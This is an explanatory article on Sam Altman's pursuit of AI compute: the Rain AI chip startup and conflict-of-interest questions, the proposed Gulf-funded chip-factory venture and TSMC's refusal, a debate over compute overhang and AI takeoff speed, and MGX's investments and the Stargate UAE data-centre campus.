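# Rain AI and Sam Altman's push for AI chips and computing power

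## Rain AI: an early bet on a cheaper chip

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Before that he ran Y Combinator, a programme that gives young companies money and advice in exchange for shares, and he has personally invested in many startups. Since 2018 he has tried several ways of getting more compute, meaning the computing power used to train and run AI models, and the chips and data centres that supply it. He first backed a small chip startup called Rain AI. He later sought money from Gulf investors for chip factories, and then for data centres, and OpenAI also designed its own chip. Rain was by far the smallest of these four efforts.

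OpenAI needs computing power for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. Most of this work happens on GPUs, general-purpose parallel chips sold mainly by Nvidia. The New York Post's *Sam Altman seeks backers for AI chipmaker to challenge Nvidia* (2024) put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 85%. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, demand for GPUs exceeded supply, and Altman publicly complained that OpenAI did not have enough of them.

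Nvidia designs its GPUs but does not make them. It sends each finished design to a foundry company such as Taiwan's TSMC, a step called tape-out. The foundry's factories, called fabs, make chips for many customers. A modern fab costs billions of dollars, but a design team can start with a few million, which is why a company as small as Rain could enter the business.

### Computing where the data sits

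Gordon Wilson and Jack Kendall were among the founders of Rain, which began in 2017 as Rain Neuromorphics. They wanted to cut the energy that AI chips waste on moving numbers around.

A neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a chip multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products, billions of times. A GPU stores the weights in memory, separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic, so it has to fetch each batch before using it. The fetching often takes more time and power than the multiplying. Epic Venture Partners (2024), a Rain investor, claimed in a press release that data movement uses 90% of the energy in other AI hardware. Chip engineers broadly agree that the problem is real, whether or not that figure is accurate.

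Rain proposed to do the multiplication inside the memory. Its early designs relied on the memristor, a component whose resistance engineers can set and which then holds that setting. In Lee (2022), in *Chip designer mimicking brain, backed by Sam Altman, gets $25 million funding*, Wilson explained that memristors act as artificial synapses, so that storage and processing happen in the same place. The physics is simple enough. Let a memristor store a weight as its conductance G, the ease with which current flows through it. Apply a voltage V that stands for the input, and the current that comes out is V × G, which is the product the network needs. Now connect many memristors to a single wire. Their currents add up by themselves:

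I = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + V₃G₃ + …

The wire carries the finished sum, and the weights stay where they are stored. This is analog computing, in which a quantity can take any value along a range, while a digital chip uses only ones and zeros. The drawback is that analog currents pick up noise, and no two memristors behave quite alike.

"Neuromorphic" means modelled on the nervous system, and Rain at first took the word fairly literally. Its Y Combinator profile describes a chip with over ten million "spiking neurons" per square centimetre, circuits that signal in short pulses as nerve cells do, wired together by tiny memristive threads. By February 2022 the company had a different design, which it called a Neuromorphic Processing Unit. It said the chip could train a network as well as run one, using a method called equilibrium propagation (Rain Neuromorphics, 2022). The circuit first settles into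 a stable state for a given input. The operator then nudges the output slightly towards the right answer and lets the circuit settle again. The difference between the two states determines how each synapse should change, and it can be measured at the synapse itself. Conventional training has to send error signals backwards through the whole network, which is much harder to build out of analog parts.

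In the 2022 announcement, Rain projected a thousandfold gain in energy efficiency over the best processors of the day. It also projected 100 times the computing power of GPUs and 10,000 times their efficiency in training. These were the company's own projections for a product that never shipped. Rain had a working prototype, taped out in 2021, but it was still far from having a chip that customers could install by the thousand, with the software to run it.

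If moving data takes 90% of the energy, a chip that moved no data would use a tenth as much, a tenfold gain in efficiency. Any further gain has to come from arithmetic that uses far less energy, which the analog circuits were meant to provide. But by May 2024, according to Epic Venture Partners, Rain was developing *digital* in-memory computing. That approach is more conservative and probably easier to build, but it gave up the analog circuits that the most spectacular claims depended on.

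Rain's target market had shifted too. Epic wrote about using the technology in drones, phones, robots and VR goggles, licensing it to larger firms, and having a first chip for customers in 2025. William Passo, by then Rain's chief executive, talked about running models like GPT-4 on any device. A chip for phones would have done little to help a company that was short of GPUs in its data centres.

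### The letter of intent

Altman led Rain's $5 million seed round, its first substantial fundraising, in 2018 and put in more than $1 million himself. Y Combinator, which he still ran, took the company into its programme afterwards. Rain's investors also included another member of OpenAI, the research engineer Scott Gray.

In 2019, the year Altman became OpenAI's chief executive, OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they became available. WIRED made the letter public in December 2023. The agreement also depended on a successful pilot of the chips, according to a person with knowledge of it cited in The Information's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* (Palazzolo, 2026). OpenAI has said it took no next steps after signing, and it never bought any of Rain's chips.

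The letter was still valuable to Rain. The sum was ten times Rain's seed round, and a startup with no product could now show investors that one of the world's best-known AI laboratories planned to be its customer. Rain did tell its investors about the letter. If that helped it raise money at a higher price, Altman's own shares gained from a letter that his company had signed. This is the most plausible form of the conflict-of-interest charge, and it would apply even if OpenAI never spent any money.

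It is hard to establish how OpenAI handled such conflicts at the time. In a letter asking Altman for documents, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited press reports about the board that briefly fired him in November 2023. According to those reports, the board knew little about his personal investments and could not work out how he might profit from deals he pursued for OpenAI. The next board set up an audit committee to review conflicts, but OpenAI disclosed no details of that committee's work.

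Altman's defence is that he recuses himself from decisions in which he has a stake. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that he had been "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI made a 2024 energy agreement with Helion, a nuclear fusion company he has backed since 2015. But he also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to look into working with Helion, and that he had vouched for the deal. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported both statements, along with a court exhibit that valued his Helion stake at $1.7 billion. Recusal from signing a deal is fairly weak protection if the same person suggested it. Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, only an indirect interest through Y Combinator, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)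 recounted. Supporters have treated that as a sign of disinterest, but it also means that much of his wealth lies in companies that OpenAI might do business with.

The obvious comparison for Rain is Cerebras, another chip startup in which Altman holds shares. Cerebras tackles the same bottleneck by putting computing and memory together on one giant digital chip, 58 times the size of Nvidia's B200 according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would add 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028 (data centres are commonly measured by the electrical power they draw). Anissa Gardizy and Valida Pau of The Information reported that OpenAI would pay more than $20 billion over three years, provide about $1 billion towards data centres, and receive warrants, which are rights to buy Cerebras shares. OpenAI could end up with as much as 10% of the company, according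 to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026). The deal transformed Cerebras, whose revenue in 2025 was about $510 million.

OpenAI committed $20 billion to Cerebras and bought no chips from Rain, although Altman's holdings in the two companies were of broadly similar size. A better explanation than Altman steering OpenAI's money towards himself is that Cerebras had a machine OpenAI could test and Rain did not. Cerebras (2026) says that the two companies' teams had met frequently since 2017, so OpenAI had had years to form a view. Altman's Cerebras stake was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025. A hostile summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation by the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) says the stake grew more than sixfold in the following six months, which would make it roughly $20 million. That is a lot of money, but it is around one per cent of the value of his stake in Helion.

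Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had a financial interest too. He disclosed in court that he owned Cerebras shares at times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026).

Helion is the more troubling case. The House committee's letter cites reporting that Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, at a price that would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold. In May 2026, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise OpenAI's documents ahead of its planned share sale. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury in Musk's suit sided with OpenAI and Altman, and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn from charity to business, so their dismissal does not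 settle whether OpenAI handled any particular investment properly.

### The forced sale

Rain raised $25 million in February 2022, its largest fundraising round. Prosperity7 Ventures, a $1 billion fund belonging to the venture arm of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, led the round. Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023) reported that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) had reviewed the deal and instructed Prosperity7 to unwind it. Within two years of investing, the fund sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm.

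CFIUS is a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that examines foreign investments for risks to national security. It originally focused on takeovers, but a 2018 law extended its reach to minority stakes in American businesses that design or make critical technologies, if the foreign investor also gets certain privileges. *Thicker Than Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, 2025) lists these as access to nonpublic technical information, a seat or an observer's place on the board, or a say in decisions about the technology. An investor who leads a funding round often asks for at least one of them. A fund can therefore come under review even if it owns only a small share of a company, and the committee can review a deal long after it closes.

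Once CFIUS finds a risk, it can negotiate or impose conditions on the investor. For example, it might bar a fund from the board or cut off its access to technical data, leaving it with a purely financial stake. If no condition seems good enough, the committee can press the parties to undo the deal by threatening to refer the matter to the president, who can block a transaction or order a sale.

Lawyers who commented on the Rain case considered full divestment unusual for a Saudi investor. Saudi Arabia is an American security partner, and milder remedies were available. The lawyers said American officials may have feared that knowledge of an advanced chip design could reach Chinese companies through a Saudi shareholder. This explanation is plausible because Washington had banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, Aramco had invested billions of dollars in China's energy sector,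 and the Saudi government was courting Chinese technology firms. Bloomberg also described the case as part of a broader increase in scrutiny of Middle Eastern funds with ties to China.

This is still an inference, because the government never published its reason. CFIUS told Bloomberg that it could not comment on transactions, and Rain, Altman and both funds did not reply. Some other feature of the deal, such as a right that Prosperity7 had negotiated, could have been the deciding factor. Bloomberg also could not establish that Rain had any part in Project Tigris, the chip venture for which Altman was then seeking money in the Middle East.

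Prosperity7's investment in Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that develops large language models, makes the China explanation look more plausible. The investment was reported in May 2024, and Schwartz notes that Prosperity7 was Zhipu's only foreign investor. CFIUS cannot have acted on this investment, because it came to light half a year after the Rain sale became public, but it shows that the same fund was willing to own parts of both countries' AI industries, which American officials are said to have worried about. It is unclear whether a shareholder in Rain would ever have passed anything useful to China, and nobody has produced evidence that Prosperity7 did.

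### How Rain ended

Rain's finances suggest that the forced sale did not kill the company, although the timing makes it look that way. Prosperity7, the Saudi fund, sold its shares to another investor, Grep VC, so Rain kept the cash it had raised in 2022. Rain also raised another $8.1 million from Epic Venture Partners in the spring of 2024, which took its total past $40 million. That June, it hired Jean-Didier Allegrucci, a former chip executive at Apple, to run its hardware engineering.

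By November 2024, Rain was trying to raise another $150 million at a valuation of roughly $600 million. A single unnamed source told the New York Post that Altman was personally pitching the round to OpenAI's investors. If so, this was a second way his position at OpenAI helped Rain, and it required no contract. The round failed. Rain's existing money was due to last until early 2025, and in February 2025 the company began looking for a buyer for itself, its patents or its staff.

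Rain ran out of money roughly when it had expected to, and the immediate cause was its failure to close a funding round. The evidence suggests the forced sale was at most a contributing cause. It removed a shareholder that had a billion dollars to invest and might well have joined the next round, and it discouraged other Gulf funds when they were among the most eager backers of AI hardware. It presumably also took up a good deal of management's time. But American investors did not step in during the year after the sale became public, even with Altman making introductions. Rain had changed its technology, had no product on sale after seven years, and was seeking several times as much money as it had raised in its history. Better-established rivals were struggling too. SambaNova, an AI chip startup valued at $5 billion in 2021, also explored selling itself after its fundraising stalled, The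 Information reported in October 2025.

OpenAI was one of the possible buyers. According to Palazzolo's sources, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Rain in talks that he had no interest in its intellectual property but might want to hire some of its employees. That ruled out an acquisition. Rain's executives were then told to rank every employee in a spreadsheet and list their strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI did not pursue any of them. In June 2025, Rain laid off nearly all its employees.

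A few months later OpenAI bought some of Rain's patents after all. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) counts sixteen, all for AI chip hardware, with the earliest claims dating from 2018. Rain was still looking for a buyer in 2025, so PatentVest's claim that OpenAI acquired the whole company in 2024 cannot be right. Companies often buy a failed firm's patents to keep them away from anyone who might sue, and OpenAI had reason to be careful, since it unveiled its own chip, made with Broadcom, in June 2026. The patent purchase is the only known payment from OpenAI to Rain. Palazzolo could not learn the price, so it is not known whether Altman and the other shareholders got anything back.

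## The chip-factory venture pitched to Gulf investors

Rain raised about $40 million in total. By late 2023, Altman was trying to raise hundreds of times as much for a chip venture of his own, and he hoped to get much of it from the Gulf. Most public information about the venture comes from newspaper reports that cite unnamed sources, plus a few remarks Altman made when asked about those reports. As far as is known, no investor signed a deal and no site was chosen for a factory.

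### From chip designer to factory network

Bloomberg first reported the venture in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had fired Altman, and Fortune ran the story as *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East*. People familiar with the talks said he had been travelling to the region to raise money for a company, code-named Tigris, that would compete with Nvidia. It would design chips like Google's Tensor Processing Units, which handle large volumes of specialised AI work, and so make ChatGPT cheaper to run. Altman had talked to Japan's SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. He wanted tens of billions of dollars, a sum that also covered a consumer device he was developing with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief.

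According to the same report, SoftBank and others had hoped to buy OpenAI shares in a sale then under way, but ended up on a waiting list. Two people said Altman urged investors to consider his new ventures in the meantime. This bears on his conflicts of interest, because investors' interest in OpenAI was helping him raise money for companies that OpenAI might not own.

At this stage, Tigris was to be a chip design firm like Rain, but with much more money, and another company would manufacture its chips. Two months later, the plan included the factories themselves. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024), again relying on unnamed sources, reported that Altman would set up a worldwide network of factories with the leading chipmakers. He had held talks with SoftBank and with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the G42 talks alone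 had aimed to raise $8 billion to $10 billion. He reportedly believed that the industry had to start immediately to have enough chips near the end of the decade. According to a Financial Times report from the same month, summarised by the data-centre news site DCD, he had also approached TSMC, and the talks also involved Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, the chairman of G42 and national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

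The Wall Street Journal reported the venture's famous cost estimate in February 2024, and Slashdot's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips* reproduces the key passage. Several people put the cost at several trillion dollars, and one of them said the project "could require raising as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion". The higher estimate came, at first, from a single anonymous source.

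The Journal also gave the fullest account of how the venture would work, which The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure* summarises. Middle Eastern and other investors would provide the money. TSMC or another existing chipmaker would build and run the fabs, preferably in the United States. Power companies would join as partners, and OpenAI would be a key customer. OpenAI could then supply the demand, which a fab's owner most needs to be sure of, and leave the manufacturing to experienced firms. A plan in which TSMC ran the factories is hard to reconcile with some later accounts that described Altman as becoming its rival.

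Even then, too much was undecided for anyone to estimate the plan's cost precisely. According to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried a week later, Altman was still choosing between a smaller effort in chips and software and a huge expansion of manufacturing. He was also considering whether to create a company separate from OpenAI and whether to add green energy to the project.

In September 2024 the New York Times, citing nine unnamed people, reported details of the pitch. Altman had toured East Asia the previous winter and told TSMC executives that his vision would take $7 trillion, many years, and 36 new chip plants as well as data centres. He also met Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman branded "podcasting bro" for his reportedly absurd plan*, the new plants would have helped companies like Nvidia meet demand, though earlier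 the chips had been meant to beat Nvidia's. By the time the story came out, the plan had shrunk to hundreds of billions of dollars and focused mainly on data centres, which OpenAI later built with Gulf money.

### What $7 trillion would have bought

The Times put the price of a plant at up to $43 billion. Thirty-six of them come to

36 × $43 billion ≈ $1.55 trillion,

which is 22% of $7 trillion, and that is with every plant at the top price. At least $5.4 trillion must have been for other things. The Information had explained what they were within days of the Journal's report. Altman had told people privately that the figure was the sum of what all participants would need to invest over a period of years, including land and power for data centres as well as chipmaking.

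There seems to have been no plan to spend the entire $7 trillion on fabs, although a lot of the ridicule in February 2024 assumed one. Nover's *Sam Altman's wish on a $7 trillion star* quotes Alexis Serfaty of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who called the sum "preposterously high" and doubted that enough people in the world could run the 300 facilities it would buy. His worry about staff is reasonable even for 36 plants.

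The $7 trillion was still equal to about 13 years of world chip sales at the 2023 level of $527 billion (Liedtke, 2024, *Sam Altman, Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger blown away by AI boom*). That comparison makes the critics' case look slightly stronger than it is, because it sets many years of spending against one year of revenue. If the spending were spread over ten years, it would come to $700 billion a year, a third more than the world spent on chips in 2023. The fabs alone would cost around $155 billion a year. The American CHIPS Act of 2022, Washington's main effort to bring chipmaking home, set aside $39 billion in grants (Hawkins, 2024, *Intel, TSMC, and Samsung are demanding Biden double the funds on hand*), which would not pay for one of Altman's plants at the top price.

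Altman and OpenAI have both disputed the multitrillion-dollar figure. About twelve days after the Journal's story, Altman dodged a question about the number at an Intel event, saying the "kernel of truth" was that the world would need many more chips for AI, and that "we are not in a place where we have numbers yet". On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, he said he had never claimed to be raising $7 trillion. His post that it might as well be $8 trillion was a joke about misinformation. In September, OpenAI's spokeswoman went further, saying the company had never pursued investments in the trillions and that such a sum could at most be what was needed over several decades, according to heise online's *Sam Altman wanted 36 new chip factories from TSMC and others*.

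Nearly all of these statements are compatible. Altman could have told TSMC that the world needed to spend $7 trillion without asking any investor for it, and The Information reported roughly that. The September denial is the hardest to accept because it came from OpenAI, whose chief executive had, by several accounts, used the figure in his own pitch. Altman never denied the underlying aim. In February 2024 he wrote on X that the world needed more fab capacity, energy and data centres than anyone was planning, and that OpenAI would try to help.

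Altman argued on the podcast that the market for phone chips is limited because most people want one phone, whereas demand for compute is more like demand for energy, where the amount people use depends on the price. If compute were cheap, he would have an AI read his email all day, but if it were expensive, he would save it for curing cancer. On this view, a forecast of chip demand means little unless it includes a price, and a big enough increase in supply would lower the price and lead people to use more.

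Altman later spoke more openly about sums on this scale. In August 2025 he predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025). Quartz's *Sam Altman is tired of people questioning OpenAI's business model* put the company's planned spending on computing at $1.4 trillion, against reported revenue of about $13 billion a year. OpenAI's plans alone come to a fifth of the total that had sounded absurd for a worldwide consortium.

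### Why TSMC said no

The Times reported that TSMC executives began calling Altman a "podcasting bro". After TSMC's 2024 shareholders' meeting, the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the record that Altman was "too aggressive for me to believe", according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman's $7 trillion chip ambitions are 'too aggressive,' TSMC chief says* (2024). The article, which drew on Reuters, reported the request for roughly three dozen factories months before the Times did.

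TSMC had a commercial reason too. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's chip plans were 'too aggressive' for TSMC* reports that the company needs to run a fab at 80% of capacity or more, and its forecasts did not show enough demand to fill over 30 new ones. Most of a fab's cost is the building and machines, which the owner must pay for whether or not orders come in. TrendForce, a chip market research firm, says TSMC's executives regarded even a few extra fabs as a serious risk. Outside money would have covered part of that risk, but TSMC would still have had to find the engineers and would have faced falling prices if the industry ended up with far too many factories.

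Two years later, TSMC's forecast looks too low. Wei told reporters in June 2026 that "customer demand is so high, and we can only support so much", according to The Standard's *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand would like to hike prices*. Altman was right that demand would rise and that construction needed to start early, since fabs take years to build. But the shortage does not show that 36 more fabs would have been full, and Wei remains skeptical of outsiders' giant plans. When asked that same month about Elon Musk's proposed "terafab", a plant for a million wafers a month, he replied "good luck" and said it would take a long time, according to KrASIA's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*.

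### Permission from Washington

Altman told some potential investors that he could not go ahead without the US government's approval, according to the Bloomberg report in TechCentral. He met Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and sought meetings with other officials.

Altman needed the US government's goodwill wherever the fabs were built. If Gulf funds invested in an American chip company, CFIUS could review the deal, and CFIUS had just made a Saudi fund sell its shares in Rain. If the fabs were built in the Gulf, the chipmaking equipment would need export licences, because in October 2023 Washington had extended its China chip export controls to much of the Middle East. Antitrust law was another obstacle, because it bars the same person from being a director or officer of two companies that compete directly, and Altman was thinking of running a new chip company alongside OpenAI.

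The worry about the Gulf was again its ties to China. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked Raimondo to consider sanctions on G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates, citing its links with Huawei and other blacklisted Chinese companies. G42 said soon afterwards that it would cut back its business in China. The Journal reported that, apart from the links to China, officials did not want a foreign state to control a strategic supply of chips, or Abu Dhabi to gain too much power in the AI market.

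Jimmy Goodrich, a chip policy specialist, argued publicly against the plan in *Silicon Valley Should Carefully Assess Its AI and Semiconductor Dealings*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. He feared that Chinese researchers would get access to supercomputers in the Gulf that they could not buy at home. He also argued that a crash programme would take scarce engineers away from existing chipmakers and, if it worked, cause a glut. His alternative kept much of Altman's structure and differed mainly in who would pay for the fabs and where they would be built. AI companies, chip designers, foundries and the government would jointly own a very large foundry in the United States, so the customers' own investment would guarantee demand. TSMC was already using a similar model in Germany and Japan.

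Raimondo's public comment was mild. She told the Intel event that the number of chips AI executives said they needed was "mind-boggling". No agency publicly rejected the venture, which never reached a deal. But the Times's sources said that security concerns about the UAE cut the talks short, and that under American influence the plan changed to putting fabs in the United States first. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as ‘podcasting bro’* noted that relations were already improving by then. That same week, President Biden and the Emirati president had told their officials to draft a memorandum on working together on AI. It is unclear whether Washington or TSMC did more to stop the fabs, but TSMC's refusal alone would probably have been enough, since only three companies could make such chips.

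### The compute overhang objection

People who worry about AI safety had a different complaint, which was that the venture contradicted OpenAI's own argument for building advanced AI quickly.

OpenAI set out that argument in February 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by Altman. The essay defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It says that a slow takeoff, meaning a slow transition from the first AGI to much more powerful successors, is easier to make safe because people have time to find problems and adapt. It favours getting to AGI soon, partly because this makes for "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

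A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that AI developers could use but are not yet using to full effect. Chips get cheaper and more plentiful every year, so the later researchers work out how to build AGI, the more chips they will have available to scale the system up or run vast numbers of copies almost at once. If they work it out while chips are scarce, each further step has to wait for more hardware. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of the venture calculated that if the price of compute halves every two and a half years, it will be 256 times lower after 20 years, and what once cost $7 trillion will cost $27 billion, which several companies could afford.

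The journalist Garrison Lovely raised this objection the day after the Journal's story, in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. The case for building AGI soon depends on chips being scarce when it arrives, and Altman was trying to make them abundant. Lovely wrote that cheaper compute "speeds things up without any necessary increase in understanding". OpenAI also suggested in its essay that leading developers may at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models.

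The report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* helps explain why chip supply should affect the speed of takeoff. It estimates that training AGI would take 10,000 times more effective compute (hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) than training an AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. The length of the takeoff is largely the time needed to close that gap. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, this takes four years. If new fabs help push the growth to twentyfold, it takes about three. These growth rates are only illustrations, but adding fabs would shorten the takeoff, which is the opposite of what Altman said he wanted.

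Defenders of the venture had some good replies, most of them in the LessWrong thread under Lovely's essay. An engineer who works on AI accelerators argued that the danger comes from idle chips, while new chips today go straight into AI clusters, where developers see the results and learn of problems as they scale up. He added that accelerators are specialised for current kinds of network, so a radically new kind of AI might not run well on them. This reply has some force, since an overhang is dangerous because of the sudden jump, which steady growth in use avoids. However, the owner of a chip that is busy answering ChatGPT users can switch it to a more valuable use as soon as one comes along. Another participant answered that a world with more accelerators surely has more that could run a new algorithm, however specialised most of them are.

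A second defender said that pushing all technology forward makes the arrival of AGI less of a shock, because AI nearly as good will already be everywhere. His opponent replied that if a century of progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive the next morning, which is about as fast as a takeoff can be. So acceleration does not always slow the takeoff. The effect depends on which input is holding AI back, and anyone who wants a slow takeoff should avoid speeding up that input. If it is chips, as Altman's overhang argument supposes, then chip factories are the worst thing to speed up. The defender conceded that he might have got carried away. He then argued instead that the $7 trillion was mostly aspiration, and that whatever part of it happened would have happened anyway.

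The objection is valid as a charge of inconsistency, because Altman had not dropped the premise. In the same podcast in which he called for far more compute, he repeated that short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination. He could have defended the fabs on other grounds, for instance that gradual deployment matters more than the total stock of chips, but then he would have had to give up scarcity as a reason to hurry. The objection does not refute the essay's other reason for short timelines, which is that they make it easier for developers to coordinate. Lovely said only that he found that reason far from obvious.

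It is much less certain whether the fabs would have made the world less safe. If AGI requires a new idea, more chips would make the jump bigger when somebody has it. If progress comes from steadily scaling up existing methods, the extra chips would mostly bring everything forward, which leaves less time for safety research but would not necessarily produce a jump. The timing would have been poor in either case, because Altman wanted the new supply near the end of the decade, which could be just when AGI arrived on the short timelines OpenAI itself preferred. Although the fabs were never built, the compute still came. After OpenAI's 2025 deals, which he put at up to $1.5 trillion, Lovely wrote that his essay had "unfortunately for the rest of us, aged quite well".

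## Gulf money in OpenAI's data centres

Gulf investors have put money into OpenAI and its data centres, though as far as is known they never paid for a chip factory. The main investor is MGX, a fund that Abu Dhabi created for AI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) traces the idea for the fund to 2023. MGX opened in March 2024 with two founding partners, G42 and the state investor Mubadala. Altman had talked to both about chips.

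MGX, the fund that owns OpenAI shares, and G42, the company building OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi, answer to much the same people. Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser, controls G42 and chairs MGX. Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman attended an MGX board meeting in 2025, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, and a photo caption in SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* identifies them as G42's chief executive and general counsel.

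### What MGX has bought

MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, in a funding round that valued the company at $157 billion. It did not disclose the amount, and EnterpriseAM noted reports that some of the round's money came through special purpose vehicles, companies in which several backers pool money to buy shares. In 2025, MGX made what Abu Dhabi called an "additional major investment" at a $300 billion valuation, again without disclosing the amount. In October 2025, it joined a group that bought $6.6 billion of OpenAI shares at a $500 billion valuation, according to Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Joins US$6.6 Billion Share Sale Of OpenAI*. The sellers were employees and early investors, so OpenAI received no new money (Wamda, 2025).

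In March 2026 MGX was one of the co-leads of a $122 billion round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to OpenAI (2026). By Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026), MGX and seven other named firms were to supply only about $10 billion of it. Even if MGX had paid that whole amount by itself, it would have received

$10 billion ÷ $852 billion ≈ 1.2%

of the company. Its earlier shares come on top of that and have risen a great deal in value, but nothing published suggests a stake anywhere near large enough for control.

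MGX may matter more to OpenAI when other investors hesitate. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a price it had set itself, and that a group of UAE funds including MGX was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion. A month later OpenAI had raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below the $1.5 trillion it had first sought. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026) names two participants, MGX and SoftBank.

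MGX also helped to pay for Stargate. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* introduced it in January 2025 as a new company that would spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI, $100 billion of it immediately. Its initial shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. OpenAI and SoftBank were each to put in $19 billion, and Oracle and MGX $7 billion between them, according to a report in The Information that Data Center Dynamics summarised. MGX's part was therefore at most 7% of the first $100 billion, and the founders expected to borrow much of the rest. It is hard to tell what MGX's money bought, because by May 2025 OpenAI was calling Stargate its "AI infrastructure platform", which covered projects with quite different owners.

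### Stargate UAE

One of those projects is in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt (GW) campus of AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States and said G42 would lead the consortium behind it. Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt, was announced a week later, with a cost of about $30 billion.

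G42 is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project*. Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco supplies networking and security, and SoftBank is also a partner. The partners have said less about who will use the cluster. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* notes that up to half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the site. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said it could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Both descriptions suggest the site will be used mostly for inference, though neither rules out training.

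The first stage is 200 megawatts, about a quarter of what OpenAI has ordered from Cerebras. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so this stage could run at most

200,000 kW ÷ 140 kW × 72 ≈ 103,000 chips.

The real number will be lower, because cooling and other equipment also need power.

In return, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites. The White House went further in its fact sheet on Trump's visit, saying the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. OpenAI also cited an Emirati promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy. That is more than twice the UAE's annual GDP, so it is better read as an ambition than a spending plan.

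All the chips need an American export licence before they can be shipped to Abu Dhabi. According to press reports, the Commerce Department issued the first licences under the deal in October 2025, after the UAE had made firm plans for its investments in the United States. Those licences covered American companies but not G42. In November the department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. By the calculation above, that many chips would use about 68 megawatts, a third of the first stage's capacity.

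### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters for *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran had also targeted the nearby Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

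State-backed companies kept building the campus after taking steps to protect their workers at the height of the war, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In September 2026 the first 200 megawatts had not yet opened but were due before the end of the year.

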